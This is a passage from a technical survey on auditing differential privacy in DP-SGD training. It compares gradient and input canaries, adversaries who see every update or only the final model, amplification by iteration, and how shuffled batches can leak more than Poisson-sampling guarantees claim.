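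The strongest adversary also chooses the rest of the dataset. It labels random inputs with the untrained model's own predictions, so the model already fits them and their gradients are close to zero. A learning rate of zero keeps the model in that state. Each update then contains almost only noise and, in some steps, the canary. At a theoretical ε of 4, the audited ε was 3.6.

That last result holds only if the adversary sees the updates. With a learning rate of zero, the final model is identical to the initial one, so an adversary who saw only the final model would learn nothing.

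### Problems with the 2021 comparison

Nasr and colleagues suggested that theorists might prove a better guarantee by assuming that the adversary can insert only records, not gradients. Their finding about intermediate models supported this suggestion, since it implied that hiding the updates would do little to improve the guarantee.

That finding depends on how the adversary used the intermediate models. An average or maximum of losses only indirectly reflects what any one update contains. An adversary who sees the updates can measure how far each one points along the canary's gradient, as the 2023 audit did. The 2021 experiment shows that one score improved little with the extra access, and a better score might have improved much more.

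The rise from 0.25 to 0.37 is also small for an experiment with 1,000 trials. If an attack guesses "present" in 100 of 1,000 runs with the canary and 50 of 1,000 without it, the logarithm of the ratio of those rates has a standard deviation of about 0.17 from chance alone, which is larger than the 0.12 increase.

The jump to 3.6 is also hard to interpret, because the audit with the crafted dataset used a million trials while the others used 1,000. If the scores follow normal distributions and the true ε is 4, even the best possible attack would typically certify an ε of only about 1.3 from 1,000 trials on each dataset. Some of the apparent benefit of crafting the dataset therefore came from running more trials.

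### Gradient canaries on natural data

The 2023 audit by Nasr and colleagues confirmed that statistics had been a large part of the problem. It tested the wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 at a theoretical ε of 4, with gradient canaries, full visibility and Clopper–Pearson limits. The older conversion from error rates gave an audited ε of 1.37. A conversion based on the trade-off curve of DP-SGD gave 3.40, which showed that an audit could be nearly tight on ordinary photographs, without a crafted dataset.

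Better statistics may not explain all of the improvement since 2021. The earlier gradient attack added the canary to batches at random, whereas the 2023 audit inserted it at every step.

The 2023 team also compared a gradient canary that stayed on the same coordinate throughout training with one that moved to a new coordinate at every step, and found little difference. An adversary who can insert only records has more reason to adapt them during training, because a record's gradient changes with the model, while a fixed gradient keeps its full length.

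### Input canaries when every update is visible

In 2023, Nasr and colleagues isolated the effect of inserting gradients by keeping every update visible and restricting the adversary to ordinary inputs. The adversary could craft a new image for each step, but the training code computed and clipped the image's gradient. The score was again a dot product with the noisy sum.

The best canaries were images whose gradients were nearly perpendicular to those of ordinary images, and they gave much tighter results than mislabelled, blank or adversarially altered images. The adversary cannot see the exact gradients in the batch, so the crafting method estimates their average from similar data. It then adjusts the canary's pixels until its gradient is as close as possible to perpendicular to that average.

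On the wide ResNet, the audited ε was close to the theoretical value for ε below about 10, with both real and random images. On the smaller convolutional network, a large gap remained on CIFAR-10. The 2021 experiments also used small networks, which may partly explain why restricting the adversary to records seemed to help so much.

The result for the wide ResNet makes the 2021 suggestion to theorists less promising. A proof that assumed only ordinary records and visible updates would have to hold for every network, including those on which a crafted image leaks almost as much as a chosen gradient. To give a much smaller ε, the proof would also have to assume something about the network or its training.

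### Why early steps leak most

The nearly tight result used only the first 250 of 2,500 training steps. When the auditors used all the steps, they had ten times as many scores but got a lower audited ε. Observations from late in training generally weakened the audit.

If later steps leak less, the nearly tight result can overstate what the adversary learns in total, because it comes from composing an estimate from the early steps over the whole run. As an extreme case, suppose that the canary enters every step, the first 250 steps leak at the full rate, and the other 2,250 leak nothing. The total μ would then be √0.1 ≈ 0.32 of its full value, and an ε of 8 would shrink to about 2.1.

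Nasr and colleagues left the cause of the decline open. A likely explanation is that the canary's gradient gets shorter as the model learns. For a canary with clipped gradient ḡₜ, the leakage of step t is at most

μₜ = ‖ḡₜ‖/(σC).

The crafting method does nothing to keep the gradient long, since it controls the gradient's direction and ignores its length.

Measurements in *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model* fit this explanation. Over 30 training runs, the length of a canary's gradient varied during training and differed between architectures. Such variation could explain the weaker late steps and the contrast between the wide ResNet and the smaller network.

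The results on random images also fit this explanation. With random pixels and labels, the 2023 audit did not find that early steps leaked more. A network can't learn general patterns from such data, so the gradients should shrink less. None of these observations tests the explanation directly, but an auditor could do so by recording the canary's gradient length at each step and checking whether leakage rises and falls with it.

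### When only the final model is visible

Hiding the updates changed which canary worked better. *The Last Iterate Advantage* compares gradient and input canaries on a wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with an adversary who sees only the final model. The gradient canary had a single nonzero entry, and the adversary took its dot product with the final weights. For the input canary, the adversary used the usual loss score.

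When the other training records were ordinary photographs, the input canary gave a higher audited ε than the gradient canary. The gradient canary had produced nearly tight results when every update was visible, but with the updates hidden, its audited ε fell well below even the heuristic ε from the linear-loss formula. According to the paper, a loss-based attack still works without the intermediate models because it never relied on them, whereas the earlier gradient attacks relied heavily on inspecting each update.

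This explains why the input canary kept its strength, but it doesn't fully explain why the gradient canary lost so much, because the final weights contain the sum of all the updates, including every insertion of the canary. One possible reason for the loss is that the other records' gradients also add up.

Suppose that in a given run, the other records push the canary's coordinate in the same direction at every step, by a tenth of the noise's standard deviation. The direction varies from run to run, so the adversary cannot predict the push and subtract it. In a single update, the push is negligible. Over 2,500 steps, it adds up to 250 standard deviations of one step's noise. The noise is independent at each step, so it grows only to √2,500 = 50, and the canary has to be detected against a background five times as large as the noise.

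The paper's artificial test, in which all the other gradients were zero, supports this account, because the gradient canary recovered there.

An image also has an advantage over a fixed gradient, which pushes in the same direction however the model has changed. The training code recomputes the image's gradient from the current weights, so if noise or other records undo what the model has learned about the image, the next gradient tends to restore it.

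### Choosing a quieter parameter

A better gradient canary can reverse the order again. In *Beyond Membership*, Pradhan, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues (2025) used a trial training run to find the parameter that changed least, then put the canary's entire length on that parameter. Their adversary saw only the final weights and measured how far the parameter had moved from its starting value.

They compared this canary with three kinds of input canary: an image with altered pixels, a mislabelled image and a natural image from outside the training set. They chose each canary so that its gradient pointed as far as possible from that of the record it replaced. The main test fine-tuned the last layer of a large pre-trained image model on 500 CIFAR-10 images, with 2,500 training runs per estimate. The gradient canary gave the highest audited ε. It also gave a tight audit in a text-classification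 test, where the input canaries did not.

The difference was larger when Pradhan and colleagues trained a small network from scratch on 50,000 Purchase records. The gradient canary's audited ε stayed close to the theoretical value, while the input canaries gave much weaker results. The input canaries also weakened at later steps, especially when each record entered few batches. They were sensitive to the clipping limit, the learning rate and the number of steps. A lower sampling rate also weakened the gradient canary, but less.

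These audits replace one record with another instead of adding or removing one. The gradient canary pushes the chosen parameter one way for the original record and the opposite way for its replacement, which doubles the distance between the two cases. The audited values are therefore not directly comparable with those from add/remove audits. Both types of canary used the same convention, though, so comparing them is fair.

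This canary's success fits the idea that other records' gradients had hidden the earlier one, since the least-changing parameter should have the least background movement. But other differences may have contributed. Pradhan and colleagues subtracted the parameter's starting value, which removes any variation in the initial weights, while *The Last Iterate Advantage* describes a score based on the final weights. The networks were also very different. In *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model*, carefully crafted gradients also outperformed crafted records against the final model. The weak result in *The Last Iterate Advantage* therefore seems to be due more to the particular gradient attack used than to a general limit on gradient canaries.

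### How the two assumptions interact

The following table combines the results for the wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, with ordinary photographs as the other training records.

| What the adversary observes | Gradient canary | Input canary |
|---|---|---|
| Every update | 7.09 at a theoretical ε of 8 | Close to the theoretical ε, for values below about 10 |
| Only the final model | Weaker than the input canary | About 1.6 at a theoretical ε of 8 |

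On this network, seeing the updates appears to matter more. When the updates are visible, replacing the gradient canary with an image lowers the audited ε only slightly. Hiding the updates from an adversary who inserts images cuts the audited ε to about a fifth of the theoretical value. The result differs on the smaller network, where switching from gradients to images lowers the audited ε substantially even when every update is visible.

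However, the comparison within the right-hand column varies more than whether the adversary sees the updates. An adversary who saw every update could craft a new image for each step, and the audit relied on the early steps. When only the final model was visible, the adversary had to use a single image for the whole run, and that image entered the batches at random. Nasr and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that they could not easily separate the effect of hiding the updates from the effect of random sampling.

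The two powers also depend on each other in principle. An adversary who sees the current weights can compute the gradient that any image would produce and insert it directly, so inserting gradients is at least as powerful as inserting images. When the updates are hidden, the adversary cannot compute that gradient, but the training code still computes it for a planted image. A gradient fixed in advance may then be stronger or weaker than an image, depending on the network and on how well the adversary chose each one.

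An experiment that changes both assumptions at once cannot show which one made the difference. In Modi and colleagues' filter experiments, for example, the successful gradient attacks also used the training history. The combination defeated the filter, but we can't tell from these results whether inserting gradients would have been enough if the trainer had kept the checkpoints private.

Using a single label for both assumptions hides these differences. Nasr and colleagues used "white-box" in 2023 both for adversaries who insert gradients and for those who insert images, although the two produced very different results on the smaller network. In the same paper, "black-box" meant that the adversary plants an image and observes the finished model. *The Last Iterate Advantage* uses the term for an adversary who inserts gradients and inspects the final weights. A table of results could therefore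 list both the stronger input canary and the weaker gradient canary from that paper's comparison as "black-box" audits of the same model.

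## Whether hiding the intermediate updates reduces leakage

Auditors who see only the final model usually find less leakage than auditors who see every update. Either hiding the updates protects the data, or the attacks on the final model are too weak to detect the leakage. Which explanation is right depends largely on how often a record is used in training and how later updates respond to its effect.

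### An example with 100 steps

Suppose DP-SGD runs for 100 steps with C = 1 and σ = 10, and the other records' gradients never change. An adversary who knows those records can subtract their contribution, leaving only the canary's contribution and the noise. We can ignore the learning rate and batch size because they scale the canary's contribution and the noise by the same factor.

Suppose the canary shifts every update by 1 in the same direction, as in the idealized case described earlier. For the full-state adversary, composition gives μ = √(100 × 0.1²) = 1. The hidden-state adversary sees only the sum of the updates. The canary shifts that sum by 100, and the noise in it has standard deviation √100 × 10 = 100, so μ is again 1.

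For both adversaries, ε ≈ 4.4 at δ = 10⁻⁵. Hiding the updates does not reduce leakage, because every update carries the same evidence and the sum preserves all of it.

If the canary enters only the first step, the full-state adversary looks at the first update and gets μ = 1/10 = 0.1. The hidden-state adversary must detect a shift of 1 in noise of 100, so μ = 1/100 = 0.01. Hiding the updates cuts ε from about 0.34 to about 0.03.

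More generally, if the canary enters m of T steps and the adversary knows which ones, the two values are

μ (full-state) = √m/σ  and  μ (hidden-state) = m/(σ√T).

Hiding the updates therefore multiplies μ by √(m/T). A record that takes part in a quarter of the steps keeps half of its μ.

This result depends on the gradients being constant. In a real network, the canary changes the model, which changes the gradients for the other records. Those gradients may erase or amplify the canary's effect.

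### Privacy amplification by iteration

In 2018, Feldman and colleagues proved that hiding the intermediate updates protects records used early in training if the loss is convex (bowl-shaped) and smooth (its gradient changes at a limited rate). They called this privacy amplification by iteration.

The proof compares two training runs that differ only in whether the first step included the canary. After that step, the runs use the same records, and their models are at most one clipped gradient apart. If later steps never increase this gap, the noise from all the steps can help hide it.

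The proof uses Rényi divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. Hiding a gap a with noise of standard deviation s gives a divergence of αa²/(2s²), where α is a parameter of the measure. In the example, hiding the whole gap of 1 with one step's noise gives a divergence of α/200. Hiding a hundredth of the gap at each of 100 steps gives a total of 100 × α(0.01)²/200 = α/20,000, which is the divergence for a Gaussian release with μ = 0.01. The general proof gives the same answer as the example.

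The later a record is used, the less protection it gets, because only the noise added from that step onwards counts in the proof. A record used in the last step is protected only by that step's noise.

Convexity ensures that the gap between two models doesn't grow. For example, suppose each model has a single parameter, at 3 and 2, and the learning rate is 0.1. Under the convex loss θ²/2, one step moves them to 2.7 and 1.8, and the gap shrinks from 1 to 0.9. Under the non-convex loss −θ²/2, they move to 3.3 and 2.2, and the gap grows to 1.1. A hundred such steps would multiply the gap by about 13,800.

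Hiding the intermediate updates still gives some protection when the gap grows, because the same loss also magnifies earlier noise. If the other records' gradients come from the loss −θ²/2 and aren't clipped, the hidden-state adversary in the single-step example gets μ ≈ 0.042, compared with 0.01 under constant gradients and 0.1 when every update is visible. But further training hardly lowers this value, because noise from late steps is too small to hide the magnified gap.

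### Why leakage can level off

Amplification by iteration doesn't directly show how much a record leaks when training uses it repeatedly. Composition gives a bound for this case, but the bound grows with every step. Altschuler and Talwar (2022), in *Privacy of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent*, proved that for smooth convex losses the leakage of the final model can stop growing. Their result also requires that whenever a step takes the parameters outside a bounded region, the program moves them back to the nearest point inside it.

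At a point shortly before the end of training, the two runs can't be further apart than the width of the region, however much the canary has influenced the model. The noise in the remaining steps has to hide that gap and the canary's remaining contributions.

Suppose that the region in the example is 200 wide, training is long, and the canary enters every step. We can split the noise variance of 100 in each of the last 200 steps into two halves of 50. One half hides the canary's shift of 1 per step, which adds 200 × 1²/50 = 4 to μ². The other half hides the gap that existed before those steps, which is at most 200, by covering 1 per step. This adds another 4. The total of 8 equals the composition bound for 800 visible steps (800/100 = 8), so when the updates are hidden, training beyond 800 steps doesn't raise the bound.

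Ye and Shokri (2022), in *Differentially Private Learning Needs Hidden State*, proved a similar result for smooth losses that are strongly convex, meaning they curve upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount. Training on such a loss keeps moving the model towards the loss's minimum, so the effect of old contributions fades. If each step in the example first shrinks the parameter by 1%, the hidden-state μ for a canary that enters every step never exceeds 1.41, while the full-state μ reaches 3.16 after 1,000 steps. At δ = 10⁻⁵, these values correspond to an ε of about 6.6 for the final model and 17.9 for the full list of updates.

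Hiding the intermediate updates can protect even a record used in every training step, if the effect of earlier updates on the final model fades as training continues. That effect does not fade when the gradients are constant and the parameters are not confined to a bounded region.

Even a convex loss doesn't guarantee these results for DP-SGD, because clipping changes the gradients. Asoodeh and Diaz (2023), in *Privacy Loss of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent Might Converge*, quote Altschuler and Talwar's warning that clipped gradients "do not correspond to gradients of a convex loss". The convex proofs avoid this problem by assuming the gradients are short enough not to need clipping. Theorists still rely on convexity when they analyze the privacy of the final model. Watkins and Arora (2026), in *Differential Privacy of Gradient Descent on Perturbed Objectives*, study a different method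 that draws its noise once, before training, and releases a model after a fixed number of steps. Their guarantee avoids composition but covers only strongly convex objectives built on linear predictors.

### What theory has proved without convexity

Asoodeh and Diaz proved that leakage levels off for DP-SGD without convexity or smoothness, if the algorithm keeps the parameters in a bounded region. Their proof relies on the fact that two models in the region are never farther apart than its width, so the noise added in one step makes their distributions overlap and has some chance of making them indistinguishable.

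The bound is useful only if the noise is large compared with the region. In the example that Asoodeh and Diaz plot, the region is 3 wide and each step adds noise with a standard deviation of 1, while the clipped gradients can move a parameter vector by at most 0.02. Noise 50 times larger than the largest gradient step would erase most of what the model had learned. Even with this much noise, the limiting δ is on the order of 10⁻³ at ε = 3, far above the usual 10⁻⁵.

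Chien and Li (2024), in *Convergent Privacy Loss of Noisy-SGD without Convexity and Smoothness*, use a different argument, which extends the proof of amplification by iteration to gaps that grow. They also need a bounded region, and they require the gradient to be Hölder continuous:

‖∇f(x) − ∇f(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖^λ, with λ between 0 and 1.

This condition requires nearby models to have similar gradients. With λ = 1 it is ordinary smoothness, and a smaller λ allows the gradient to change more sharply over short distances.

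Under a nonconvex loss, the leakage levels off later and at a higher value than under a convex one. If the gap can grow by 10% a step, as under the loss −θ²/2, all the later noise together reduces the bound only about as much as five steps of noise would under a convex loss, where each step counts in full, however long training continues.

Chien and Li estimated L for a small two-layer network to show that the weaker condition can improve the bound, but they don't claim that neural networks satisfy it in general. They also point out that treating all the weights as one vector makes L large, which weakens the guarantee. Clipping remains a difficulty for their proof too. Ordinary DP-SGD doesn't confine the parameters to a bounded region, so a developer would have to change the training program to use either result.

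### A loss that stores the training history

In *It's Our Loss*, Annamalai (2024) constructed a loss function for which the final model reveals as much as the full list of updates, so no guarantee that hiding the intermediate updates reduces leakage can hold for every loss function.

A full-state adversary's best test computes a likelihood ratio at each step, which compares how probable the observed value would be with and without the canary. For an observed value v, sampling rate q and C = 1, the logarithm of this ratio is

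L(v) = ln(q · e^((2v − 1)/(2σ²)) + 1 − q).

The adversary adds up these logarithms and guesses "present" if the total is high enough. With Annamalai's loss, the training program computes this sum and stores the running total in the model's only parameter. Each step after the first works as follows.

1. The loss function splits the parameter into two parts. Rounding to the nearest 10 gives the running total, and the remainder is the latest noisy value v.
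2. It computes L(v), rounds it to two decimal places and multiplies it by 1,000, so that it occupies the tens and higher digits.
3. It returns a gradient that removes v from the parameter and adds the new number to the total.
4. DP-SGD adds fresh noise, plus the canary's contribution if the canary is in the batch. This becomes the next v.

For example, suppose σ = 1, q = 0.1 and the parameter is 341.7. The running total is 340, which represents 0.34, and v is 1.7. L(1.7) is about 0.21, so the update subtracts 1.7 and adds 210. The next model is 550 plus fresh noise, which is too small to change the tens digit, so the final model still contains the total.

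Clipping limits each record's contribution to 1, which would normally prevent a change of 210. Annamalai produces the change by having every record in the batch contribute a tiny share, which requires a huge dataset. His has ten billion records equal to zero, and the canary is one extra record equal to 1. The dataset's size also keeps the stored total accurate. Batch sizes vary randomly, but with about 100 million records per batch, a change of 210 is typically off by only 0.02.

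At the end, the adversary applies the decoding step to the final model again to recover the whole sum. Annamalai tested this with 5,000 runs on each dataset, at theoretical ε values of 1, 2, 4 and 10. He used 10% sampling for 100 steps and 1% sampling for 1,024 steps. The construction explains why the audited values matched the theoretical ones. Some were slightly higher because he used the observed error rates without confidence limits, so the audited values are estimates, not certified lower bounds.

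This loss is impractical for training useful models, but the theoretical ε of DP-SGD is supposed to hold for any loss. Annamalai's result therefore rules out proving a smaller ε for the final model from only the noise, the sampling rate and the number of steps. A proof of a smaller ε requires assumptions about the loss or the data.

Chien and Li see no conflict between Annamalai's result and their own, because the rounding in Annamalai's loss makes the gradient jump, which their continuity condition forbids. However, a steep but continuous gradient could closely imitate a jump. It would satisfy the condition with a very large constant L, but their bound would then be weak.

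### Gradient sequences chosen before training

Annamalai's loss function doesn't show how much an ordinary network leaks. In *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model*, Cebere, Bellet and Papernot audited real networks with an adversary who chooses a sequence of gradients before training and sees only the final model.

This adversary can't react to the intermediate models, unlike the adaptive adversaries in earlier audits. It does know the initial weights, the other records and which records are in each batch. Revealing the batches separates the effect of hiding the updates from the effect of random sampling. The learning rate and noise level must stay constant, which rules out tricks such as setting the learning rate to zero whenever the canary is absent.

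Each gradient in the sequence puts its full length C on one parameter, like the gradients Pradhan and colleagues later used, and the score is again how far that parameter has moved. Cebere and colleagues chose the parameter either at random or by simulating the training, and they trained 5,000 models for each audit.

When a gradient canary entered every one of 250 steps, the audited ε matched the theoretical ε on two CIFAR-10 networks, one with 62,006 parameters and the other with 11 million. Picking the canary's parameter at random was enough to get this match. A mislabelled image, scored by its loss, gave much weaker results. The gradient audit was also tight for fine-tuning the last layer of a pre-trained network, and hiding the initial weights from the adversary made no visible difference.

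Choosing the canary's parameter at random works because large networks spread ordinary gradients over many parameters. A gradient of length C spread evenly over 62,006 parameters contributes 0.004C to each, while the canary puts all of C on one. With a batch of 128, the other records would add about 0.5C to that parameter even if their contributions all had the same sign. In a network with 68 parameters, trained on housing data in batches of 400, each record would contribute 0.12C and the batch could add up to 48C. A randomly chosen parameter did not give a tight audit in that network, but choosing one by simulation made the audit nearly tight.

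Cebere and colleagues conclude that hiding the intermediate models doesn't improve a record's privacy if the record takes part in every step. Their experiments support this for networks trained for 250 steps without bounding the weights or pulling them strongly towards fixed values. The conclusion doesn't hold in general, because results for convex losses show that hiding the intermediate models does benefit such records after long enough training.

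It is also unclear whom this adversary represents. Cebere and colleagues reason that the losses of neural networks are so irregular that some record could probably produce almost any gradient sequence. They cite Feng and Tramèr, who tampered with a network's design and initial weights so that a chosen input kept producing a gradient concentrated on one parameter. Nobody has shown that an ordinary image can do this in an ordinary network. Pradhan and colleagues distinguish this kind of adversary, who can still interfere with intermediate steps, from one who only plants a record before training.

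### Inserting the gradient less often

Cebere and colleagues then inserted the canary gradient every 5 or 25 steps instead of every step, and lengthened the training so that they still inserted it 250 times. This makes no difference to a full-state adversary who knows the schedule, because there are still 250 informative updates. The theoretical ε is the same in all three cases.

The audited ε fell below the theoretical value with an interval of 5 steps, and fell further with an interval of 25. The formula from the first example gives the size the effect would have if the other gradients were constant. The values below are calculated, not audited, for σ = 4, the noise level in these experiments.

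| Canary enters | Steps | μ, every update visible | μ, final model only | ε, every update visible | ε, final model only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | 250 | 3.95 | 3.95 | 24 | 24 |
| Every 5 steps | 1,250 | 3.95 | 1.77 | 24 | 8.6 |
| Every 25 steps | 6,250 | 3.95 | 0.79 | 24 | 3.3 |

Cebere and colleagues also attribute the weaker audits to the noise that builds up between insertions. The composition proof can't count that noise as added protection, because a canary might change the gradients of other records in later steps and so preserve its effect. Their fixed gradient sequence doesn't include such changes. The gap between the audited and theoretical values could therefore mean that the final model leaks less than the theoretical value, or that a better adversary would detect more leakage by using the canary's influence on other records.

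### A loss that protects the canary's effect

To find out, Cebere and colleagues gave the adversary control of the loss as well. They reduced the problem to a model with one parameter and a canary used only in the first step. In this setting, if the other records' gradients were constant, the leakage would fall towards zero as training continued.

The adversary uses a threshold halfway between the parameter's average value after the first step with the canary and its average value without it. The other records push the parameter as far as possible toward the canary's side if it is already on that side of the threshold, and as far as possible the other way if it is not. Later noise must overcome these pushes to hide what happened in the first step.

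Whether hiding the intermediate updates reduces leakage depends on the batch size B relative to the noise level σ. At each step, the B other records can together contribute a gradient of norm up to BC, where C is the clipping norm, while the noise has standard deviation σC. Cebere and colleagues tested batches of 1 to 16 records and noise levels from 1 to 8, over 25 steps. With 16 records, the audit of the final model was tight at every noise level, so hiding the updates gave no protection.

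With small batches and more noise, the audited ε fell below the theoretical value, then levelled off above zero. A record used once therefore keeps leaking under this loss, however long training continues. Cebere and colleagues note that this affects machine unlearning, which tries to remove a record's influence from a trained model. Some unlearning methods continue noisy training without the record, but that can't guarantee complete removal for non-convex losses.

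The lower values with small batches are weaker evidence, because they show only that this adversary loses information, and a better-designed loss function might preserve more. Cebere and colleagues checked numerically that their threshold was the best for two steps, but they didn't prove that the design is optimal for longer training.

The tight values also depend on the Gaussian conversion. Suppose σ = 1 and the final parameter reveals only which side of the threshold the first step landed on. The step would land on the canary's side in 69% of runs with the canary and 31% of runs without it. Those rates alone support an ε of only ln(0.69/0.31) ≈ 0.8, but the Gaussian conversion would turn them into μ = 1 and ε ≈ 4.4. Cebere and colleagues compared the observed trade-off curve with the Gaussian one for a run with σ = 4 and found close agreement, so the final parameter probably retained more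 than the side of the threshold. Annamalai's result doesn't have this weakness, because he compared whole curves with the theoretical curve for DP-SGD.

### The disagreement over small batches

The two teams, working independently, both concluded that the final model leaks as much as the full list of updates when each batch has enough records and the loss function is badly behaved.

Annamalai concludes that hiding the intermediate updates cannot amplify privacy for non-convex losses in general. Cebere and colleagues reply that his construction relies on an unstated assumption that batches are large compared with the noise, and that he therefore overlooks the possible benefit of hiding updates when batches are small.

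They are right about the construction. Storing a change of 210 without clipping requires at least 210 records in the batch, and storing it accurately requires many more. With a batch of ten, the loss couldn't store its running total in the model. But Annamalai's central claim still holds, because one counterexample is enough to refute a guarantee for all losses and all batch sizes. A guarantee limited to small batches remains possible, although nobody has proved one for general losses.

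Small batches may matter less in practice than Cebere and colleagues suggest. Their adversary gave tight results with B/σ = 2, and their CIFAR-10 experiments used batches of 128 with σ = 4, a ratio of 32. Private training often uses batches of hundreds or thousands. At such sizes, batch size alone is unlikely to produce a better guarantee. To prove one, theorists would have to show that ordinary losses don't behave like the designed loss.

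### Why other audits of the final model find less

How often the canary is included in training explains some of the difference between the tight results for the final model and the audits that found an ε of 1.6 or 1.7 against a theoretical 8. The tight audits of ordinary networks included it in every step, while the weaker audits included it in random batches, so most of their steps added noise without adding evidence.

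Random batches also weaken the full-state adversary, though, if the adversary doesn't know when the canary took part. Return to the example of 10,000 steps with 1% sampling and σ = 4, in which the canary enters about 100 steps. Under constant gradients, the values of μ are:

| What the adversary knows | Every update visible | Final model only |
|---|---|---|
| Which steps used the canary | 2.5 | 0.25 |
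| Only the sampling rate | 0.254 | 0.250 |

Hiding the intermediate updates reduces leakage by a factor of ten when the adversary knows the batch schedule, but by almost nothing when the schedule is secret. The theoretical ε of DP-SGD with random batches already accounts for the schedule being secret. An auditor therefore can't use the large drop in the known-batch experiments to explain an equally large gap between the theoretical ε and the audited estimate when batches are secret. Based on the linear-loss heuristic's figures for CIFAR-10, hiding the updates would account for only a small part of that gap.

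The full-batch audits by Annamalai and De Cristofaro and by Yoon and colleagues support the same conclusion. Their canaries took part in every step, yet the audited ε on MNIST stayed well below the theoretical 10, so infrequent participation can't explain that gap. Unlike the gradient audits, these audits used images as canaries. An image's gradient can be smaller than C and can change as the model learns, and an adversary who can't see the intermediate models can't correct for this.

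### What is unknown for ordinary networks and data

It remains open whether any real record in an ordinary network can keep producing a gradient of nearly full length in a useful direction, and whether the same record could also change the other records' gradients so that its effect lasts through the steps in which it is absent. Cebere and colleagues think it unlikely that one record could do both as well as their designed loss does. Annamalai also leaves open whether common losses, such as cross-entropy in a network with ReLU activations, have some property that limits what the final model can store.

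Ordinary networks could leak more or less than the calculations with constant gradients suggest. Weight decay or valleys in the loss might pull runs with and without the canary together and erase its effect, while ridges might drive the runs apart. Researchers could test this by training two copies of a model with the same batches and the same noise, adding a canary to one step of one copy, and recording how the distance between them changes. A shrinking distance would suggest that later training erases the canary's effect. A growing distance wouldn't prove that the canary is detectable, since the network may magnify noise too.

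Until someone proves a bound that fits real networks, a developer who withholds the checkpoints can't claim a smaller ε for doing so. Withholding them may still protect records that training uses rarely and at known times, such as only in an early phase, but no one knows how much it helps against the best possible attack.

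## Other assumptions that change the result: sampling, background knowledge and statistics

Two auditors can give their adversaries the same view of training and the same canary and still report very different values of ε, because the result also depends on how the training program samples batches, what the adversary knows beforehand, which datasets count as neighbours, and how the auditor turns scores into a bound on ε.

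### Why the proof needs Poisson sampling

The theoretical ε of DP-SGD assumes Poisson sampling, in which each record enters each batch independently with probability q. A step leaks less if the canary may be absent from it. Suppose that a step which always includes the canary satisfies ε₀, with δ = 0. Let P₀(S) be the probability of an outcome S when the canary is not in the batch, and P₁(S) the probability when it is. With sampling, the outcome has the average probability

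(1 − q)·P₀(S) + q·P₁(S) ≤ (1 + q(e^ε₀ − 1))·P₀(S).

The sampled step therefore has an ε of ln(1 + q(e^ε₀ − 1)). For ε₀ = 1 and q = 0.01, that is 0.017. Gaussian noise requires a δ above zero, but sampling lowers ε in the same way.

The averaging is valid only if the adversary doesn't know which batches contained the canary. In the earlier example of 10,000 steps with 1% sampling and σ = 4, publishing the batch lists would raise ε from about 1.26 to about 13.

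Many programs shuffle the data instead of using Poisson sampling. They put the records in random order, split them into equal-sized batches, and reshuffle after each pass. Shuffling is faster because Poisson sampling needs random access to the whole dataset and produces batches of varying size, which slow down compiled training code.

The proof doesn't hold for shuffling because the batches are not independent. If a pass has 100 batches, the canary has a 1% chance of being in any particular one. But composition treats the earlier outputs as known, and an adversary who is sure that the first 99 batches did not contain the canary knows that the last one does. Shuffling also uses the canary in every pass, whereas Poisson sampling would leave it out of 37% of passes. Nobody has proved a tight ε for shuffled DP-SGD, so developers often shuffle the data and report the ε for Poisson sampling.

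### How much more shuffled training can leak

*To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (Annamalai, Balle and colleagues, presented in February 2026) measured the effect of this substitution. It began with a simplified version of DP-SGD that sums the numbers in each batch, adds noise and publishes every noisy sum. The canary is 1 and every other record is −1. In the neighbouring dataset, a blank record with value 0 replaces the canary.

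In a batch of fixed size, the canary replaces a −1, so its batch's sum is 2 higher than the others. The blank record raises its batch's sum by only 1. The adversary doesn't know which batch to examine, so the shift has to stand out from the noise in all of them. With 100 batches and σ = 1, the largest noise value is typically about 2.5. A shift of 2 lifts a batch above that level in 31% of passes, and a shift of 1 in only 7%. The audit's score is a likelihood ratio that accounts for every batch the canary could be in. After one pass, the audited ε was 4.01, while the analysis for Poisson sampling gives 0.73.

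Annamalai and colleagues then audited the simplified mechanism with 101 combinations of noise, batch size and number of passes from two well-known papers on private training. The audited ε was substantially higher than the claimed one in about two thirds of them. The gap was largest for a BERT language model fine-tuned on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, with a claimed ε of 3 and an audited ε of 12.7. The two values were almost equal, at 6.24 and 6.39, for one CIFAR-10 model trained with batches so large that each pass had only 11.

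The audit that found 12.7 ran the simplified mechanism with the language model's published settings, without training the model itself. The result still refutes the claimed guarantee, because the proof is supposed to hold for any loss, and a linear loss would make DP-SGD behave like the simplified mechanism. But it doesn't show how much the model leaks about a real sentence.

Shuffled training has a weaker guarantee. Each record enters one batch per pass, so the MNLI model's settings (50 passes with σ = 0.73) give a μ of at most √50/0.73 ≈ 9.7 and an ε of at most about 87. The true ε for these settings is between 12.7 and about 87.

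### Weaker adversaries and larger batches

The team also audited DP-SGD on small neural networks, with three adversaries who see every noisy update but not the batch lists. The weakest chooses only the canary's gradient. A stronger one also controls one other gradient in each batch and points it opposite to the canary's, except in the batch that contains the canary or the blank record. The strongest controls every gradient. The table shows results for Fashion-MNIST with batches of 100, after one pass through the data.

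| Gradients the adversary chooses | Theoretical ε = 1 | Theoretical ε = 2 | Theoretical ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The canary's | Below 1 | Below 2 | Below 4 |
| The canary's and one more per batch | 3.5 | 4.7 | 5.8 |
| All | 4.1 | 5.2 | 6.4 |

The weakest adversary in the table has the same powers as the one in the nearly tight 2023 audit, which tested DP-SGD without shuffling. Here it failed to detect that the theoretical ε was wrong. Reversed gradients make detection possible because they mark the batches without the canary, which recreates the contrast between a shift of 2 and a shift of 1.

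Batch size also affects the audited ε. In the 2024 version of the paper, Annamalai and colleagues report that at a theoretical ε of 1, increasing the batch size from 100 to 1,000 lowered the audited ε from 3.46 to 0.96. Some of that drop may come from the audit itself, because the other records' gradients disturb the likelihood ratio. The team thinks more observations might reveal larger gaps. The nearly equal values for the CIFAR-10 settings are better evidence that large batches narrow the gap, because the simplified mechanism has no such interference.

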